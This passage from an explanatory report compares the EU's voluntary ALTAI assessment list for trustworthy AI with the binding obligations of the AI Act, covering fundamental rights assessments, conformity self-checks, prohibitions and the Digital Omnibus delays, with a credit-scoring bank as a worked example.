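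The expert group never hid its commercial aims. The Protestant church in Germany (EKD, 2019) objected that the draft Guidelines were "business-friendly" and openly presented ethics as a way to develop "a unique brand of AI". The list's home page uses milder wording, "unique approach to AI" and "responsible competitiveness". But a commercial motive does not make the ethics insincere. Metzinger argued in the 2021 interview that ethically trustworthy technology could be Europe's selling point in the global market.

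The list's other stated purpose is to raise awareness of risks and help organisations see which safeguards they still need. The lack of sanctions can help here, since staff may answer more honestly when admitting a weakness carries no penalty. But this advantage lasts only while the answers stay private, because a team that expects its company to advertise the results has a reason to rate its own work generously.

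Microsoft (2019) commented on the draft list during the pilot. Its team reported that the questions on bias "generally led to productive conversations", which is the kind of reflection the expert group wanted. But it said too many questions required only a yes or no, which was not enough for robust oversight. At times the team could not tell whether the list was meant to prompt thinking or be a template for regulation. It added that junior employees cannot always decide on the wider effects of a product, such as job losses, so reflection in a product team may change nothing.

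A company that wanted a checklist only for show would have had little reason to ask for more probing questions. But Microsoft had also welcomed the draft in terms closer to what the critics feared. In a post on the company's blog, *Guidelines released for ethical and trustworthy AI*, Kutterer described the draft as guidance for measuring the trustworthiness of products and placed it alongside Microsoft's own self-regulatory principles. The trials do not support the claim that the list measures trustworthiness.

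Critics of the final list have mostly wanted to improve it. In *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Gavornik, Podrouzek and colleagues draw on their work with AI teams and consider the list a suitable core for an ethics assessment. They would add an analysis of the people affected, a map of how data moves through the system, and a procedure for managing risks and countermeasures. There appears to be no published case of a company using a completed ALTAI to deflect criticism or regulation, but few companies are known to have used the list, so this is weak evidence that it has not happened.

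## How the list relates to the AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, though some fall on the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Most AI systems that are not high-risk face few obligations.

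### From the Guidelines to the Act

According to the legal scholar Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, regulators elsewhere mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU opted for binding rules. The Commission's memorandum to its April 2021 proposal derives the requirements for high-risk systems from the Guidelines and mentions that more than 350 organisations had piloted them. Those organisations had tried out the draft assessment list, so the list played a small part in the law's history.

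According to European Sources Online, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position in December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023. The two reached an informal agreement in December 2023 and signed the Act on 13 June 2024. Parliament's position would have given the Guidelines more force through an article requiring everyone covered by the Act to make their best efforts to follow six general principles, which match all the Guidelines' requirements except accountability. The final Act has no such article.

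The Guidelines appear mainly in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for a law. Recital 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) says that the rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account. Recital 27 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 27*) lists all seven requirements but calls them "non-binding ethical principles". Recital 165 encourages companies to apply elements of the Guidelines voluntarily, whether or not their systems are high-risk.

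*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals have no binding force by themselves, but that courts and regulators use them to interpret a law's articles. The EU's Court of Justice held in the Nilsson case (1998) that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from a law's provisions. A regulator could therefore use recital 27 to interpret an unclear article on human oversight, but could not fine a company for neglecting societal well-being based on the recital alone.

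Article 95 is binding and also refers to the Guidelines, but it places obligations on the authorities, not companies. The AI Office, the Commission body that helps enforce the Act, and the member states must encourage voluntary codes of conduct. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 95 Codes of Conduct for Voluntary Application of Specific Requirements*, the first paragraph covers codes through which providers of systems that are not high-risk can adopt some or all of the high-risk requirements. The second paragraph, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, covers codes for all AI systems. These codes can include elements of the Guidelines and measures to reduce environmental harm, and they should have clear objectives and indicators to measure progress.

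None of these passages mentions the assessment list, and its name does not appear to occur elsewhere in the Act.

### What became law

The table matches each ALTAI requirement with the closest binding articles for high-risk systems. Providers must ensure that their systems meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, while Articles 26 and 27 cover deployers.

| Requirement | Nearest articles | What became law | What is narrower or still voluntary |
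|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14, 26 | People can monitor, override and stop the system; deployers assign competent, trained staff | Precautions against emotional attachment |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Risk management throughout the system's life; appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No general minimum level of accuracy |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Quality criteria for training, validation and test data | Privacy remains mainly a matter for the GDPR |
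| Transparency | 11, 12, 13, 26 | Technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for deployers; notice to people affected by decisions | Most technical information goes to deployers and regulators, not the public |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10, 16 | Providers look for bias in their data and reduce it; accessibility for people with disabilities | Stakeholder participation; the choice of a fairness measure |
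| Societal and environmental well-being | 26, in part | Employers inform workers before using a high-risk system at work | Energy use, loss of skills, wider effects on society |
| Accountability | 17, 26, 27 | Quality management; monitoring by deployers; rights assessments by some deployers | Ethics review boards; independent audits of most systems |

The list's technical requirements carried over best into the AI Act. Article 14 even includes the list's "stop" button. But the Act's articles use general terms such as "appropriate", so a provider still has to argue that its measures are sufficient, as it does with the list. Technical standards are supposed to make these terms more precise.

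Societal and environmental well-being is the ALTAI requirement least reflected in the AI Act. In 2021 the Commission called it too vague for a legal act, and the final Act contains no general duty to limit a system's energy use or protect jobs. It does require the Commission to request standards on reducing the energy and other resources that high-risk systems consume, and it requires providers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption. SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, calls the list of companies' environmental obligations "meager".

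### Which red lines the law drew

Article 5 prohibits certain uses of AI regardless of how well a company manages them. Digital Policy Alert lists social scoring, manipulating people's behaviour, untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet, inferring traits such as sexual orientation from biometric data, and some forms of predictive policing. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

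They cover only part of what Metzinger and Bergmann had proposed for the Guidelines:

- **Scoring of citizens.** The Act bans scoring that leads to unjustified treatment or to disadvantages in an unrelated area of life.
- **Identification by face recognition.** Police may not use it in real time in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. Identification from recordings is high-risk but legal.
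- **AI in disguise.** Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.
- **Autonomous weapons.** The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.
- **Untraceable decisions.** High-risk systems need logs and documentation, but there is no ban on models that experts cannot fully explain.
- **Artificial consciousness.** The Act has no rule on it.

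The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The provider of a general image generator can break these bans too if such output is reasonably foreseeable and there are no adequate safeguards. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

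### The duty to assess fundamental rights

The expert group recommends a fundamental rights impact assessment to every organisation that uses the list. Article 27 makes one compulsory, but for far fewer organisations. The European Commission's *Article 27* page sets out which deployers must carry it out:

- public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, for all Annex III uses except critical infrastructure
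- any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance

A private employer that screens job applicants with AI is therefore exempt, although recruitment is a high-risk use.

The deployer must complete the assessment before it first uses the system. In it, the deployer describes how, for how long and how often it will use the system, which groups of people this could affect, and what specific harm they could suffer. The deployer also describes human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. If the facts change, it must update the information.

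The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Public authorities, but not banks or insurers, must also register a summary in an EU database, most of which is open to the public.

The AI Office must develop a questionnaire template for the assessment, including an automated tool. Deployers may therefore fill in a form much like ALTAI, except that a regulator receives the answers. ALTAI's preliminary questions name particular rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression, while Article 27 names none and starts from the people affected. A deployer could use ALTAI's questions to check that it has not overlooked a right.

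Researchers and campaigners have criticised the duty. In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) argue that the relevant rights go beyond the 23 that the Act identifies. Article 27 also sets no level of risk at which a deployer must abandon its plan, so a deployer could describe a serious danger in a thorough assessment and still go ahead without breaching that article.

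Another criticism concerns the overlap with data protection. Under the original text, the rights assessment had to complement any data protection impact assessment that the GDPR required. The Omnibus now lets deployers cite or copy relevant parts of that earlier assessment. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights network, welcomes the fact that rights assessments survived pressure to weaken them, but warns that the cross-references could narrow them to data protection risks. The wording gives some protection against this, because deployers can reuse the earlier assessment only for obligations it already meets, so a document about data security would not cover discrimination. Whether regulators will send back superficial assessments is unknown, since nobody has yet had to submit one.

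The Act sets EU-wide ceilings on fines for deployers that breach Article 26, but its list of these breaches leaves out Article 27, which requires the rights assessment. Member states must set penalties for any infringement, so the fine for skipping the assessment will depend largely on national law.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is a minimum standard for public bodies and that national authorities can require stricter scrutiny. On this reading, a country could require its public bodies to answer more questions, including ones from the list. The article contrasts this with providers' duties, which are the same across the EU so that companies can sell their systems in every member state.

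### Self-assessment under the Act

Critics of the list object that nobody outside the organisation checks the answers. But providers of many high-risk systems also check their own work. The European Commission's *Article 43* page explains the rules for conformity assessment, the check that a system must pass before it goes on the market:

- For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, credit and law enforcement, the provider carries out the check itself.
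- For biometric systems, the provider can choose between its own check and one by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised. It must use a notified body if it has not fully applied the relevant technical standards.
- For products in Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in the existing safety law, which may or may not involve a notified body.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps for a provider that checks its own system. The provider verifies that its quality management meets Article 17, compares the technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems, and checks that the design process matches that documentation.

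Under both the voluntary list and the binding Act, a provider's staff could be too generous in assessing their own system. But the Act requires the provider to assess defined requirements, keep the documentation for ten years, sign a declaration of conformity, and give regulators evidence on request. ALTAI has no penalty for rating a weak system "fully adequate". For the Act, Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fines as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information.

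These safeguards only work if regulators check them. A declaration that no one examines is not much better evidence than an ALTAI radar chart. The Commission can extend checks by notified bodies to the other Annex III areas. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider how well providers' own checks have worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

### A credit-scoring system under both

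An imaginary bank that develops a model to score loan applicants, and then uses it, is both provider and deployer.

The bank chooses whether to assess the model with the list. If it does, its team answers questions about bias, oversight and explanations, supplies its own definition of fairness, and rates its measures from 0 to 4. The bank can ignore the recommendations, and applicants see the result only if the bank shares it.

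Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, the bank has to do the following with a new model:

1. As provider, it sets up risk management, examines its data for bias, tests accuracy, and builds in logs and human oversight.
2. It documents this work, carries out the conformity assessment itself, signs the declaration and registers the model in the EU database.
3. As deployer, it completes the rights assessment before first use and sends the results to the regulator, which for a bank is normally the financial supervisor.
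4. During use, it assigns trained people to oversee the model, monitors how it works and tells applicants that it uses AI. A rejected applicant can request an explanation of the model's role and complain to the regulator.

De Volksbank had not searched systematically for bias or trained the model's users. Under the Act, these gaps could put a bank in breach of Articles 10 and 26. De Volksbank also lacked a settled definition of fairness, and the Act might not resolve that. Article 10 refers to discrimination that EU law prohibits, but it does not specify which statistical measure of fairness a bank should use.

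If the bank bought the model instead, Article 13 would entitle it to instructions covering accuracy, known risks and oversight. The Norwegian resale platform lacked this kind of information when it tried the list. The platform would probably still lack it today, because Annex III does not list shopping recommenders as a high-risk use.

### The position in December 2026

Neither the provider's requirements nor the deployer's duties in this example apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, National Law Review reports. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I. Legislators postponed the rules mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

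The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which also delays Article 27, in Section 3. Article 27 covers only Annex III uses, so it now applies from 2 December 2027. Article 43 is in Section 5, which the Omnibus did not postpone by name, but a provider has no binding requirements to check its system against until Section 2 applies.

The high-risk rules will not apply to a system already on the market or in use before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, an analysis by a group that defends civic freedoms, predicts that providers will rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline. They have an incentive to do so, since a private bank, for example, could keep using an unchanged scoring model indefinitely,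 though the GDPR and discrimination law would still apply to it.

Other parts of the Act already apply, including the prohibitions, the rule on chatbots, and a duty to support staff's knowledge of AI, which the Omnibus made less strict. On these topics, answering "no" to a question in the list can point to a breach of the law.

### What use this leaves for the list

The list is most useful for systems outside the high-risk class, such as the resale platform's recommender, because few of the Act's duties apply to them. An industry group drafting a code of conduct under Article 95 could also take questions from the list. The group would have to add the objectives and indicators the article calls for, since the list has only self-ratings.

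Most of the Act also does not apply directly to some dangerous systems. Cars come under separate vehicle safety laws, so only a few of the Act's articles would apply directly to an emergency brake like SMIRK. The EU is supposed to add the high-risk requirements to those laws later. Until then, a supplier could use the list to look for questions that its existing safety work does not cover.

A provider preparing for December 2027 will learn more from Articles 9 to 15 than from the list, because regulators will enforce the articles. The list can still help the provider's staff notice missing training or undocumented data early. It also covers effects that the Act mostly leaves out, such as job losses and emotional attachment.

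Completing the list does not show compliance with the Act. If a provider follows the harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU has officially recognised), its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover, but completing ALTAI gives no such presumption. Its questions also predate the Act and do not separate the provider's duties from the deployer's. A company can show a regulator its completed list as background, but it must still produce the technical documentation, test results and logs that the Act requires.
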